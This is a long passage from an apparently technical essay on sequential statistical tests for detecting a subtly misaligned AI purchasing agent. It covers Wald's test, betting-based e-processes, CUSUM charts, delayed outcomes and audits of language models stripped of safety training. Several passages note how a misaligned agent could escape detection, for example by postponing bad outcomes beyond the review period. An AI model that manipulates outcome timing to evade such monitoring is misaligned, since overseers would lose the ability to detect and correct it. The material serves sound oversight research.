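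Suppose an overseer tests an aligned agent five times, at equal intervals, and rejects it the first time the ordinary test gives a significant result. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A two-sided test, which also rejects agents with unusually high averages, has a real false alarm rate of about 14% if its nominal rate is 5%. For the one-sided test in our example, the real rate is about 13%. Both rates are lower than the 23% for five independent measures because the tests share much of their data.

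Each additional test raises the chance of rejecting an aligned agent at some point. An overseer who tested the purchasing agent every week until all 619 contracts had settled would reject an aligned agent about 30% of the time. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies that applied an ordinary two-sided test 100 times as data arrived, and 37.6% of the studies produced a false alarm.

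If the test is repeated without limit as results arrive, an agent that exactly meets the standard is certain to fail, as Zhou and colleagues note. Its average saving gets closer to 6%, but so does the threshold. The gap between the average and 6%, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

Reporting the result as a Bayesian probability doesn't stop repeated checks from raising the false alarm rate. In *E-Values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated trials of a useless treatment, checking the results 20 times in each trial. Stopping as soon as the calculated probability that the treatment was better than the control reached 97.5% gave false alarms in 13.5% of trials, compared with a target of 2.5%.

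### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which the overseer can update after every contract. The overseer keeps a running total of the logarithms of the contracts' likelihood ratios, the measure of evidence introduced earlier. A contract whose saving is y standard deviations below 6% adds

0.1y − 0.005.

A saving of 4% adds 0.015, a loss of 8% adds 0.135, and a saving of 20% subtracts 0.145.

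The test has two thresholds, which depend only on the two error rates:

- If the likelihood ratio for the whole record reaches (1 − β)/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16, a total of 2.77, the overseer rejects the agent.
- If the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, a total of −1.56, the overseer clears the agent.
- Between the two, the overseer waits for the next contract.

The upper threshold limits false alarms because the misaligned agent is at least 16 times as likely as the aligned one to produce any record that leads to rejection. The misaligned agent produces such records 80% of the time, so the aligned agent can produce them at most 80%/16, or 5%, of the time. The same reasoning gives the lower threshold.

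The twenty contracts from the first section, which averaged 4%, bring the total to only 0.3, about a ninth of the way to rejection.

Wald calculated the average length of the test by dividing the average final total by the average amount each contract adds. A misaligned agent's total ends at 2.77 in 80% of cases and at −1.56 in the other 20%, which averages 1.91. Each of its contracts adds 0.005 on average, so the test takes about 1.91/0.005 = 381 contracts. An aligned agent's total ends at −1.34 on average and falls by 0.005 per contract, so its test takes about 268 contracts. The last of those contracts would settle in week 52 for the misaligned agent and week 40 for the aligned one, compared with week 75 for the fixed test. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer contracts on average in either case.

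These figures assume the total stops exactly on a threshold. In practice it overshoots a little, which makes the test 4% to 5% longer on average and its errors slightly rarer.

A single run can take much longer than the average. About 17% of misaligned agents and 9% of aligned ones would need more than the 619 contracts of the fixed test, and for 4% of misaligned agents the test would still not have reached a decision after 1,000. An agent halfway between the two hypotheses, with an average saving of 5.5%, needs about 432 contracts on average, more than an aligned or a misaligned agent, because its total tends neither to rise nor to fall.

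### Betting against the null hypothesis

An overseer who would rather keep watching the agent than clear it can remove the lower threshold. The easiest way to see why this is safe is to think of the test as a series of bets.

The overseer starts with $1 and, on each contract, bets all the money they have that the agent is misaligned. Each outcome multiplies the money by that contract's likelihood ratio. A loss of 8% turns $1 into $1.14, and a saving of 20% turns it into $0.87. If the agent is aligned, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the expected value of the money never exceeds $1, whatever rule the overseer uses to decide when to stop. A running measure of evidence with this property under the null hypothesis, here that the agent is aligned, is called an e-process.

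If the bets are fair, the money has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). With α at 5%, the threshold is $20. If an overseer who planned to stop at $20 got there more than one time in twenty, the average amount at stopping would be above the starting $1, which is impossible with fair bets. So the overseer can reject the agent whenever the money reaches $20. The test is anytime-valid: its false alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often the overseer looks and whenever the test stops.

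If the agent is misaligned by exactly 0.1 standard deviations, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.005 per contract, so it takes about ln(20)/0.005 = 599 contracts on average to reach the threshold of ln(20). That is longer than Wald's test takes, but an open-ended test eventually catches every such agent, while Wald's test clears a fifth of them. The open-ended test would catch half of the agents within about 450 contracts, but one in ten would take more than 1,200. An overseer who gave up after 619 contracts would catch about 65% of them, compared with 80% for the fixed test.

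If the agent is aligned, the money in the bets shrinks toward zero, but the test never formally clears the agent. To clear it, the overseer can run a second series of bets against the opposite hypothesis, that the agent falls short by at least one point. Sokolova and Sokolov tried this in simulated trials of a treatment that worked, but too weakly to matter. With a 10% error rate, the second series stopped 53.5% of the trials early.

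### When the effect size is unknown

The bets above suit an agent with an effect size of exactly 0.1, which the overseer doesn't know in advance. A wrong guess doesn't cause false alarms. The null hypothesis can also be composite, covering every agent that averages at least 6%, because the bets lose money on average against an agent that does better. (They do assume that savings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of at most 10 points. The Catoni-style test for heavy tails is an e-process too, which is why its threshold was also 3.0.)

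Guessing the effect size wrongly makes the test take longer. If the overseer bets as if the effect size were λ when it is really δ, the logarithm of the money grows on average by λδ − λ²/2 per contract. With a true effect of 0.1, a guess of 0.05 raises the average length of the test from 599 contracts to 799. A guess of 0.2 gives no growth, and with any higher guess the money tends to shrink even though the agent is misaligned.

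Small bets can be worse than large ones when the number of observations is limited. In the trials that Sokolova and Sokolov simulated, with at most 200 patients per group, betting 31% of the money on each pair of patients worked best, with a power of 72%. Betting 50% gave 59%, and betting 10% gave 12%.

One remedy is to split the money. The overseer could put 25 cents on each of four effect sizes, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and reject when the four bets together reach $20. If the true effect is 0.1, the 25 cents on that effect size would have to grow 80-fold in the worst case, which takes about 876 contracts on average. Another remedy is to estimate the effect from earlier contracts and bet accordingly, as long as the overseer fixes each bet before seeing its outcome. This can reduce power a lot. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example with 100 observations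 and an effect size of 0.3. The ordinary fixed test has 91% power. A sequential test has 79% if the effect size is known in advance and 47% if it has to be estimated along the way.

The overseer can also use bets to estimate how much the agent saves. The overseer runs a separate series of bets against each candidate average, such as 4.9% or 5.3%, and drops a candidate once the bets against it reach $20. The remaining candidates form a 95% confidence sequence. After 619 contracts, it would extend at least 1.2 points either side of the observed average, compared with 0.8 points for an ordinary 95% interval, but the overseer can check it every week without weakening the 95% guarantee.

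### What the freedom to stop costs

Statisticians disagree about how much power a test must lose to be anytime-valid. Medicine has traditionally used group-sequential designs instead, which fix a schedule of looks in advance and set a stricter threshold at each to keep the overall false alarm rate at the chosen level. In Patra and Jha's example, a study with one look halfway and one at the end requires a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true) below about 0.005 at the first look and 0.048 at the second. The second threshold is only slightly stricter than the 0.05 that would apply without the early look.

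Sokolova and Sokolov compared the approaches in 50,000 simulated trials with up to 200 patients per group, 20 looks at the data and a target false alarm rate of 2.5%. The response rate was 30% without the treatment and 45% with it.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Power | Average patients per group if the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test at every look | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |
| Bayesian threshold, uncorrected | 13.5% | 93.2% | 76 |
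| Group-sequential | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-process | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Bayesian threshold, corrected | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |

The e-process had 14 percentage points less power than the group-sequential design, partly because its false alarm rate was only half of what the target allowed. Ville's inequality keeps that rate within the target even if the overseer watches forever, so some of the allowed rate goes unused when a trial ends at 200 patients.

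The difference in power between the group-sequential design and the e-process depends on the size of the effect. It was only about 2 percentage points for a 20-point effect on a rare outcome, but for a 10-point effect with five looks, the group-sequential design had 55% power and the e-process had 26%. A subtly misaligned agent usually has small effects. In a simulation based on a real Covid-19 trial, where a steroid cut deaths from 25.7% to 22.9%, an e-process with 2,000 patients per group had 31% power.

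Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when researchers check the results after every pair of patients, with 75% power for the e-process and 10% for the group-sequential design. This result doesn't look reliable. The group-sequential rule had a false alarm rate of 4.3% instead of 2.5%, so the two methods weren't compared at the same false alarm rate. And for a normally distributed total, the standard theory gives their boundary about 86% power even when the results are checked continuously. The 10% figure probably comes from how their test statistic behaves with the first few patients.

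The same theory gives the purchasing overseer a simple rule. The company stops the test after at most 663 contracts, and rejects the agent as soon as its total shortfall against the 6% standard exceeds $252,000. An aligned agent has a 2.5% chance of finishing with a shortfall above that limit. An aligned agent that reaches the limit is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of ever reaching the limit is twice as high, or 5%. The next table compares this rule with the others at an effect size of 0.1.

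| Test | Most contracts it can need | Average if misaligned | Average if aligned | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 619 | 619 | 619 | 80% |
| Wald's test | No limit | 381 | 268 | 80% |
| Limit on the total shortfall | 663 | 466 | 654 | 80% |
| Open-ended bets | No limit | 599 | Usually never ends | 100% eventually |

Two recent papers argue that a test can be anytime-valid with little loss of power. Koning and van Meer start from any valid test with a fixed number of observations. At each point they calculate the probability that this test will end in rejection, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis is true from then on. In the purchasing example, this probability starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.29 after 310 contracts averaging exactly 5%. At the end it is 1 if the original test rejects and 0 if it doesn't, so no power is lost.

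The test's running value seldom reaches 1 before the end. In Koning and van Meer's illustration, it stayed above 0.999 after 77 of 100 observations, but the last observations could in theory still have changed the verdict. An overseer who stops early will therefore usually have a value below 1 and no verdict. Koning and van Meer prove that the overseer can use this value as the false alarm rate of a follow-up test. An overseer who stopped at 0.29 could test the agent on new contracts at a 29% false alarm rate, and the whole procedure would still have a false alarm rate of 5%.

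*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) uses the same prediction to stop the test early. Its method runs the final test at a slightly stricter level, such as 4.75% instead of 5%, and uses the remaining error allowance to reject early if the predicted probability passes a threshold set by simulation. This lowers power by about half a percentage point, or requires at most 2% more observations, and saves 20% to 25% of the observations on average when the null hypothesis is false. In the paper's main example, with an effect size of 0.13, the fixed test had 90% power, the new method had 91% with a slightly higher maximum number of observations, and an e-process had 44%.

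That last comparison overstates how much power an e-process loses, because most of the gap comes from a poorly matched bet. A bet matched to the true effect would have had about 80% power in the same example. The rest of the gap exists because both new methods require the overseer to set a maximum number of observations in advance, while an e-process doesn't. A company that knows it will replace the agent after a certain number of contracts should use that number as the maximum and choose one of the new methods for their greater power. An e-process suits an overseer who doesn't know how long the agent will stay in use.

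### Sequential tests of AI models

Researchers have already used these methods on AI models, mostly in settings where they can produce outcomes whenever they like.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a test for changed behaviour. The test gives the same prompts to a trusted model and a possibly altered one, scores both answers, for example for toxicity, and bets that the scores differ. A small neural network, trained on the earlier batches, chooses each bet. The tester can set a tolerance so that small changes don't count. In the main experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from three small language models, saving ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples per test and 48 repetitions, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama model almost 80% of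 the time. A large change took far fewer samples to detect, with 100 enough in nearly every run that compared two models with very different translation ability.

The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but the researchers ran that check only 24 times per model. Even a test with a true rate of 10% would produce at most one false alarm in 24 runs about 29% of the time, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence of a low rate than the experiment is. The test is also not designed to detect isolated changes, such as a hidden instruction that takes effect only after a particular phrase.

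Zhou and colleagues let an auditor choose which cases to examine next, based on the results so far. The auditor bets that the system performs below a required level on some subgroup of cases, and may change the subgroup at any time. One experiment used difficult science questions and a simulated model that did badly on advanced chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reject the model after 15 to 25 questions, while auditors who had to find it needed more.

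In a second experiment, they audited a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category, against a required 83%. An auditor who focused on such a category would gain about 0.17 nats of information per case, 34 times as much as from a purchasing contract, and would need about 17 cases on average to detect the failure. So conclusions from 20 observations are believable when the failure is large and the auditor knows, or quickly learns, where to look. This doesn't imply that 20 contracts could reveal a one-point shortfall spread over all purchases.

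The paper also provides a test for concluding that the system has passed. The auditor can declare a pass only after using up a search budget fixed in advance, because Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test could usefully do so earlier. A pass is also only as convincing as the search, since auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weak subgroup.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a confidence sequence to estimate a new model's accuracy on a benchmark, stopping once the range is narrow enough. They use earlier models' results to choose questions they expect to be more informative. In their simulated tests, choosing questions at random was competitive in every setting when they built the confidence sequence from bets. The range narrowed more slowly when the new model differed more from the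 earlier ones, because its answers were harder to predict. In one experiment with 500 questions, some runs used all of them without reaching the desired precision. The paper is preliminary, but it suggests that evaluators can't rely on clever task selection to shorten a test by much.

### When an agent turns bad midway

The analysis so far assumes that the agent was either aligned or misaligned from the start. But an agent might change after an update, or when it begins to handle a new kind of contract. Its earlier good record would then delay detection. After a year of aligned work, the logarithm of the overseer's money would have fallen to about −2.6. If the agent then became misaligned, the overseer would need about 1,119 contracts, instead of 599, to recover that loss and reach $20.

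The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control and avoids this delay. It uses the same running total as Wald's test, except that the total can't fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 0.1y − 0.005).

The overseer raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. A long run of good contracts keeps the score near zero, so earlier good results don't hide a later decline.

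The drawback is that an aligned agent will eventually set off a false alarm, because its score keeps returning to zero and starting again. The overseer therefore chooses how long an aligned agent should work, on average, before a false alarm, rather than a false alarm rate of 5%. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but also delays real ones. The delays in the next table are for the worst case, in which the score is zero when the agent turns bad.

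| Threshold (h) | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,040 contracts (2 years) | 247 contracts (25 weeks) |
| 3 | 3,690 contracts (7 years) | 432 contracts (43 weeks) |
| 4 | 11,200 contracts (22 years) | 627 contracts (63 weeks) |
| 5 | 32,100 contracts (62 years) | 825 contracts (82 weeks) |

Raising the threshold by 1 cuts false alarms to roughly a third and adds just under 200 contracts to the delay. With a threshold of 3, a change would cost the company about $216,000 before the alarm, plus the losses on contracts that haven't settled yet. A company with one agent might accept a false alarm every seven years. A company with fifty such agents would get about seven a year and would probably want a threshold of 5. Medical regulators face the same choice when they apply these charts to doctors' records.

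An overseer who needs a strict 5% limit on false alarms can spread the initial dollar over possible starting dates. Zhou and colleagues do this in their audits because an auditor may need time to find a weak subgroup. In their experiments, spreading the money improved detection when the auditor also learned the bet size along the way. For the purchasing agent, the overseer could set aside 5 cents for a new series of bets in each of the next 20 quarters. If the agent turned bad at the start of a quarter, that quarter's 5 cents would have to grow 400-fold to reach $20 on its own, which takes about 1,198 contracts on average. This is nearly three times the delay of a CUSUM with a threshold of 3, but the chance of any false alarm over the five years stays below 5%.

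## Running the test when outcomes arrive late

The previous section mostly measured the length of a test in contracts, but the company has to plan in weeks. If the agent completes r episodes a week and the test needs N settled ones, the verdict comes after

T = N/r + D

weeks, where D is the settlement delay. The agent takes N/r weeks to sign the contracts, and the last one takes another D weeks to settle. In the purchasing example, this gives the 75 weeks of the fixed test. Wald's sequential test, with its average of 381 contracts for a misaligned agent, takes 38.1 + 13 weeks, or about 51.

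If the agent keeps working throughout, the number of contracts it has signed by the verdict is

rT = N + rD.

For the sequential test this is 381 + 130 = 511 contracts, of which the last 130 are still pending. By then a misaligned agent has cost the company about $255,000, including $65,000 on the pending contracts, which did not affect the verdict.

*A multi-stage drop-the-losers design for multi-arm clinical trials* describes the same relationship in medicine, where the recruitment rate and the delay together determine how many patients doctors have treated but not yet assessed. A busier agent therefore reaches a verdict sooner but does more damage on the way. At 20 contracts a week, the sequential test would take 32 weeks instead of 51, but the agent would sign 641 contracts instead of 511 and cost the company $65,000 more. (This assumes that the extra contracts are independent of the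 others.)

### What early stopping still saves

When contracts take a long time to settle, the agent keeps signing new ones before the results of earlier ones are known, so early stopping prevents fewer contracts. The rule from the previous section rejects the agent once its total shortfall exceeds $252,000 and ends after at most 663 contracts. The next table shows how many contracts a misaligned agent signs on average under this rule if the company lets it sign at most 663 before the test reaches a verdict.

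| Settlement delay | Contracts signed on average | Saved by early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 466 | 197 |
| 4 weeks | 497 | 166 |
| 13 weeks | 560 | 103 |
| 26 weeks | 627 | 36 |
| 52 weeks | 663 | Less than 1 |

The 13-week delay in our example removes almost half of the saving. With a 26-week delay, the company would do slightly better with the fixed test, which has the same power and needs only 619 contracts.

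A longer delay reduces the number of episodes that early stopping saves, but not the time it saves. The rule ends on average about 20 weeks before its maximum, whatever the delay, because D adds the same number of weeks to the average duration and the maximum. Hampson and Jennison (2013), in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, found a similar contrast in clinical trials, where a longer delay reduces the saving in patients more than the saving in time. Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response*, use an economic model to work out when it is best to test sequentially, fix the sample size in advance, or not experiment at all.

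### When late outcomes differ from early ones

In our example every contract settles after exactly 13 weeks, so the outcomes arrive in the order the agent signed the contracts. In a real accounts department, some contracts might settle after 8 weeks and others after 40, so the contracts settled by a given date may not be representative of all those signed.

If lateness is unrelated to the outcome, the overseer can add each contract to the test as it settles. The delays then reorder independent outcomes without regard to their values, which leaves them independent, so bets against the null hypothesis stay fair. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, prove a version of this for a question-answering service whose answers take time to check. The proof requires the overseer to fix each bet before seeing the batch of outcomes it applies to, and covers only a system that doesn't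 change in the meantime. In simulations with seven patterns of delay, the false alarm rate was between 1.9% and 2.2%, against a limit of 5%.

But bad outcomes often take longer to appear than good ones. Suppose contracts without a dispute save 7.5% on average and settle after 13 weeks, while disputed contracts lose 7.5% on average and settle after 39 weeks. An aligned agent has disputes on a tenth of its contracts, so it saves 0.9 × 7.5% − 0.1 × 7.5% = 6% on average. A misaligned agent has disputes on a sixth, so it saves 5%. Both agents sign ten contracts a week.

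| Week | Aligned agent's average on settled contracts | Misaligned agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 52 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| 75 | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| 104 | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| After everything settles | 6.0% | 5.0% |

Until week 39 the two agents have the same average, and both look better than the 6% standard. In week 75, when the fixed test was due to end, the misaligned agent still appears to save 5.9%. An overseer who tested the settled contracts would reject the agent less than 10% of the time, instead of 80%.

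The opposite pattern causes false alarms. If the company recorded cancelled orders as losses within a week but took 13 weeks to confirm a saving, an aligned agent's first outcomes would all be losses.

The simplest remedy is to count every contract at the same age. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* recommends this for tumours, which can take weeks to respond to treatment. Doctors allow each patient a fixed period, say three months, and then record whether the tumour responded. In the dispute example the period would have to be 39 weeks, which moves the end of the fixed test from week 75 to week 101. A 13-week period would keep false alarms under control if the overseer cut off the reference record at the same age. But it would also hide the misalignment, because the two agents differ only in their disputes. (The number of contracts still open after 13 weeks would be a clue,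 and the next section discusses such early indicators.)

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, take a more cautious approach that requires no assumption about which outcomes are late. They choose between versions of a customer-service system using scores from an AI judge, which they correct with human audits that arrive later. Their confidence sequence widens by

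P/(πN),

where P is the number of pending audits, N the number of cases evaluated, and π the smallest probability with which the system requests an audit. This allows for the worst possible result from every pending audit, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1.

For the purchasing agent, this allowance is far too large to be useful. The company learns the outcome of every contract eventually, so π is 1. If savings can be up to 40 points above or below 6%, then 130 pending contracts out of 511 widen the margin of error by 40 × 130/511, or about 10 points. To reduce that to half a point, the agent would have to sign 10,400 contracts, which would take 20 years.

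The method works better when delays are short and differences large. In an experiment by Ao and colleagues, one model was right every time and the other about 7% of the time. Most audits came back after a few rounds, and all came back within 50. The method chose the better model in all 60 trials, and the delays added at most three rounds to the median trial. Ao and colleagues also prove that if audit delays have a maximum length, they postpone the decision by at most that length. This proof assumes that an audit's delay is unrelated to its outcome. They add that delays don't affect the cost of the audits, which is true for a fixed list of audits, but a system that keeps requesting audits while it waits has to pay for those too.

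### When the agent's choices affect the timing

A purchasing agent can influence when its outcomes arrive, for example by agreeing to staged deliveries or a year-end rebate, so two agents that save the same amount can have different records on the same date. Lindon and Kallus (2026) note in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* that analysts routinely count outcomes as zero until they arrive. If two aligned agents both save 6%, but one's contracts settle after 13 weeks and the other's after 20, that method would give them averages of 4.5% and 3.7% in week 51. The gap is almost as large as the shortfall we want to detect.

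They study randomised experiments in which the treatment can change whether an outcome occurs, when it occurs and how large it is. Participants may join at different times (staggered entry). The effect they estimate depends on the date. In purchasing terms, it is the total saving the company would have booked by week t if the agent had handled every contract, minus the total if a trusted buyer had handled them all.

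A sequential test of this difference bets against the null hypothesis. The bets are fair only if the quantity being bet on is a martingale, meaning that its expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far. The error in the estimated difference isn't a martingale, so bets on it wouldn't be fair.

A single contract shows why. Suppose it saves $3,000 whoever handles it, but settles in week 13 with the agent and in week 20 with the buyer. The company assigns it by tossing a coin. The analyst doubles every recorded saving to make up for the half of all contracts that each side doesn't get. If the agent gets the contract, its estimated total in week 13 is $6,000, which is $3,000 too high. The buyer's estimated total is zero, which is correct until week 20, when the contract would have settled with the buyer, and $3,000 too low from then on. The estimated difference, agent minus buyer,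 is therefore $3,000 too high from week 13 and $6,000 too high from week 20. If the buyer gets the contract, the difference is too low by the same amounts. Anyone who knew the error in week 13 could predict the error in week 20 exactly, and could win money by betting on it.

Lindon and Kallus prove that, apart from special cases, the error is not a martingale under any filtration (a rule for what information counts as known at each moment). For a martingale, the covariance between an earlier and a later value equals the variance of the earlier one. In the one-contract example, with the error measured in units of $3,000, the covariance is 2 and the variance is 1. Neither number depends on the filtration, so changing it can't make them equal.

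They fix this by treating the two sides separately. The error in the agent's total alone is a martingale if we imagine learning the result of each coin toss when that contract would settle with the agent. The same is true of the buyer's total, using the buyer's settlement times. So they build a confidence sequence for each side, each with an error rate of 2.5%, and add the two margins of error. In large samples, the combined sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true difference. Although adding margins usually loses precision, with an even split the combined sequence is no wider than a standard conservative benchmark, and it can be up to 29% narrower when one side's outcomes arrive much sooner than the other's.

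In a simulation with 500 participants, the treatment produced outcomes much earlier than the control, but the outcomes were smaller and more participants never had one. The treatment was therefore ahead at first but behind by the end. In 99% of 200 random assignments, the method's confidence sequence for the difference contained the true value at all times. In a trial release of new software to a random half of devices, the method detected an increase in crashes almost immediately, even though a memory fault can take minutes or hours to crash a device.

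The overseer can't tell from a valid estimate of the savings booked so far which side will be ahead once everything settles. Lindon and Kallus acknowledge that the better treatment may depend on how long one waits, and suggest that in many cases researchers should keep monitoring until they have observed every participant for a period fixed in advance. For purchasing, this period should cover the latest payment the agent is allowed to agree to. If there were no limit on how late payments could fall due, a misaligned agent could postpone bad outcomes beyond any period the overseer chose.

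### Pending contracts after a provisional stop

Suppose the agent's total shortfall passes $252,000 in week 51. The rule is to reject, but 130 contracts are pending, and the total may be different in week 64.

Hampson and Jennison give the example of a cholesterol trial that stops because its test statistic is 2.4, just above the threshold of 2.3. After the pending patients' results arrive, the statistic falls to 2.1, and it's unclear whether the researchers can claim a positive result. The number of pending patients can be large. In a stroke trial called ASCLEPIOS, the monitoring board recommended closing recruitment based on 140 responses, when another 89 patients had incomplete records.

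The purchasing overseer could ignore the pending contracts, since the 5% limit on false alarms already covers the moment when the total first passes $252,000. But the outcomes of those contracts are relevant evidence, and they will arrive anyway. Medical researchers often can't ignore such evidence. *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* (Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the European Medicines Agency requires trials to use the data from all patients.

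Alternatively, the overseer could require the total to exceed $252,000 at the provisional stop and again after the pending contracts settle. The total shortfall on the 130 pending contracts averages zero for an aligned agent and $65,000 for a misaligned one, with a standard deviation of about $57,000. An aligned agent that reached the limit through bad luck would drop back below it half the time, compared with 13% of the time for a misaligned agent. The second check would therefore prevent some false alarms, which were already rare enough, but lose some correct rejections.

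Earlier methods for handling pending data had this weakness. *Sequential tests and estimates after overrunning based on p-value combination* (2008) cites simulations in which pending data reversed the conclusion in perhaps 3% or 4% of trials. It treats the loss of power as the more serious problem, because late data can cancel an early rejection but are unlikely to produce one that the trial missed.

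Hampson and Jennison avoid most of this loss by planning for the pending data from the start. At each interim analysis, researchers use the results so far only to decide whether to stop recruiting. If they stop, they wait for the pending results and then compare all the data with a separate decision threshold, which can be lower than the one for stopping. In the purchasing example, the overseer could stop the agent provisionally at $252,000 and confirm the rejection if the final total is at least $195,000. This rule would reverse about 16% of false alarms but less than 2% of correct rejections.

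They work out a full design for a version of the cholesterol trial, with a false alarm rate of 2.5% and 90% power. A fixed test needs 86 patients. Their design needs at most 96, and about 69 on average over a range of possible treatment effects. At each interim analysis, 16 patients' outcomes are still pending.

The design can also reverse a decision in the other direction. If recruitment stops because the treatment looks useless, the pending results may still be good enough to show that it works. Similarly, the overseer would provisionally clear the purchasing agent after good early results, then reject it because the pending contracts turned out badly. In a later version of the design, researchers can't claim success after stopping for poor results.

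These designs seem to have only a small practical advantage over simpler ones. Schüürhuis and colleagues compared them with ordinary two-stage designs and found limited gains, which depended heavily on when the interim analysis took place and how much data was pending. They conclude that researchers can choose between the designs on practical grounds. One practical difference is that Hampson and Jennison's design doesn't allow recruitment to restart after it stops, whereas a newer design by Schüürhuis and others lets a trial pause and reopen. The newer design is closer to the company's situation, because the company can suspend an agent and reinstate it later.

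### Whether to keep signing

*Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (2023) describes the choice researchers face at an interim analysis. They can pause recruitment until the data arrive, which lengthens the study, or continue and recruit many participants who can't benefit from the analysis. The company can also take a middle course by giving the agent fewer contracts and assigning the rest to human buyers.

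The next table compares these choices over the period before a misaligned agent receives any verdict. The first two rows use the sequential test's average of 381 contracts. The last row assumes that the overseer tests the agent after each batch of 100 contracts and needs four batches.

| Pace during the test | Weeks to a verdict | Contracts signed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a week | 51 | 511 | $255,000 |
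| Five a week | 89 | 446 | $223,000 |
| Sign 100, wait for them to settle, repeat | 92 | 400 | $200,000 |

Most of the loss comes from contracts that the test needs however fast the agent works. Slowing or pausing the agent would save the company at most $65,000 and delay the verdict by about nine months, and the company would have to find someone else to negotiate the other contracts. Unless the agent could do serious harm in the meantime, it is probably better to let it work at full pace until there is a provisional rejection.

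After a provisional rejection, new contracts won't help with the decision, because they would settle after the 130 that the overseer is waiting for. If the agent is misaligned, it loses $500 per contract, so another 13 weeks would cost $65,000 at full pace or $13,000 at two contracts a week. Suspending the agent would prevent this loss, but the company would have to pay people to do the work. If they cost $200 more per contract than the agent, suspension is worthwhile when the probability that the agent is misaligned is above 200/500, or 40%.

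### Tests that value an early rejection

Betting according to the agent's true effect size makes the overseer's money grow fastest in the long run, but it doesn't necessarily give the best chance of rejecting a bad agent early. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) assign a reward to each possible rejection time and look for the bets that maximise the expected reward, while keeping the usual limit on false alarms.

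With a hard deadline, the reward for a rejection is the same at any time up to the deadline and zero afterward. If outcomes are normally distributed, the best test never rejects before the deadline and is equivalent to the ordinary fixed test. An overseer who wants early rejections therefore has to reward them explicitly.

One way to do this is to let the reward decay as e^(−t/S), where t is the number of settled contracts at rejection and S sets how fast the reward declines. Clerico and colleagues derive a simple, nearly optimal strategy for this case. The overseer bets as if the effect size were

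δ + 2/(δS),

which is larger than the true value. If S is 520 contracts, or one year of signing, the overseer should bet as if the effect size were 0.138 instead of 0.1. By the usual approximation, this test would catch 38% of misaligned agents within the first 300 settled contracts, compared with 29% for a bet matched to the true effect. But more agents would escape for a long time. After 1,200 contracts it would have caught 84% of them, compared with 90%.

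The overseer can easily be too impatient. If S is 200 contracts, the formula gives an effect size of 0.2, at which the money no longer tends to grow. If S is 100, the overseer bets as if the effect size were 0.3 and catches only about 37% of misaligned agents, however long the test continues. The overseer must also specify the true effect size in advance to use this method.

If the company counts the 13-week settlement delay as part of the wait, every reward is multiplied by the same factor, which is e^(−130/520), or 0.78, when S is 520. The test is then worth 22% less to the company, but the best bet stays the same. A fixed end date is more restrictive. If the company will replace the agent at the end of week 52, only the 390 contracts from the first 39 weeks can settle in time to count.

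## Shortening the wait

A verdict takes N/r + D weeks, so the overseer can get one sooner by needing fewer contracts, having them signed faster, or finding out earlier how they turned out. In the fixed test, signing takes 62 of the 75 weeks, and waiting for the last contract to settle takes the other 13. Most of the possible time saving therefore comes from learning more from each contract, so that fewer are needed.

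### Adjusting for known features

We have already seen the overseer score each contract as its actual saving minus a predicted one, so that an agent with difficult contracts doesn't look misaligned. The same subtraction removes noise. If features known at signing explain a share R² of the variance in savings, the scores have a variance of only (1 − R²)σ², and the test needs

N = (1 − R²)(z_α + z_β)²/δ²

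contracts. With an R² of 0.75, the standard deviation of the scores is 5 points instead of 10. The number of contracts falls from 619 to 155, and the test ends in week 29.

That R² is optimistic. If office supplies save 9% and machine parts 3%, the difference contributes only 9 to a variance of 100, so knowing the type of goods reduces the number of contracts only to 563. Better features would help, but none can predict run-to-run luck. If luck accounts for 40 of the 100, as in our earlier breakdown, R² can't exceed 0.6 and the test needs at least 248 contracts.

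Adjustment also makes a small reference record more useful. With 500 reference contracts, no number of agent contracts was enough without adjustment, but about 224 are enough with an R² of 0.75, if we ignore errors in the fitted model. The overseer should measure R² on past contracts not used to fit the model, because a model with many features can fit chance variation in the data it was fitted to.

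### Pairing contracts

Pairing does the same thing without anyone needing to know which features matter. The company finds two orders for the same item in the same week and tosses a coin to decide which goes to the agent and which to a trusted buyer. The difference between the two savings doesn't depend on how hard the item is to buy. If pairing removes all 60 points of variance between contracts, the difference has a variance of 80 instead of 200. The comparison then needs 495 pairs instead of 1,237 contracts on each side, and signing them takes 99 weeks instead of 247.

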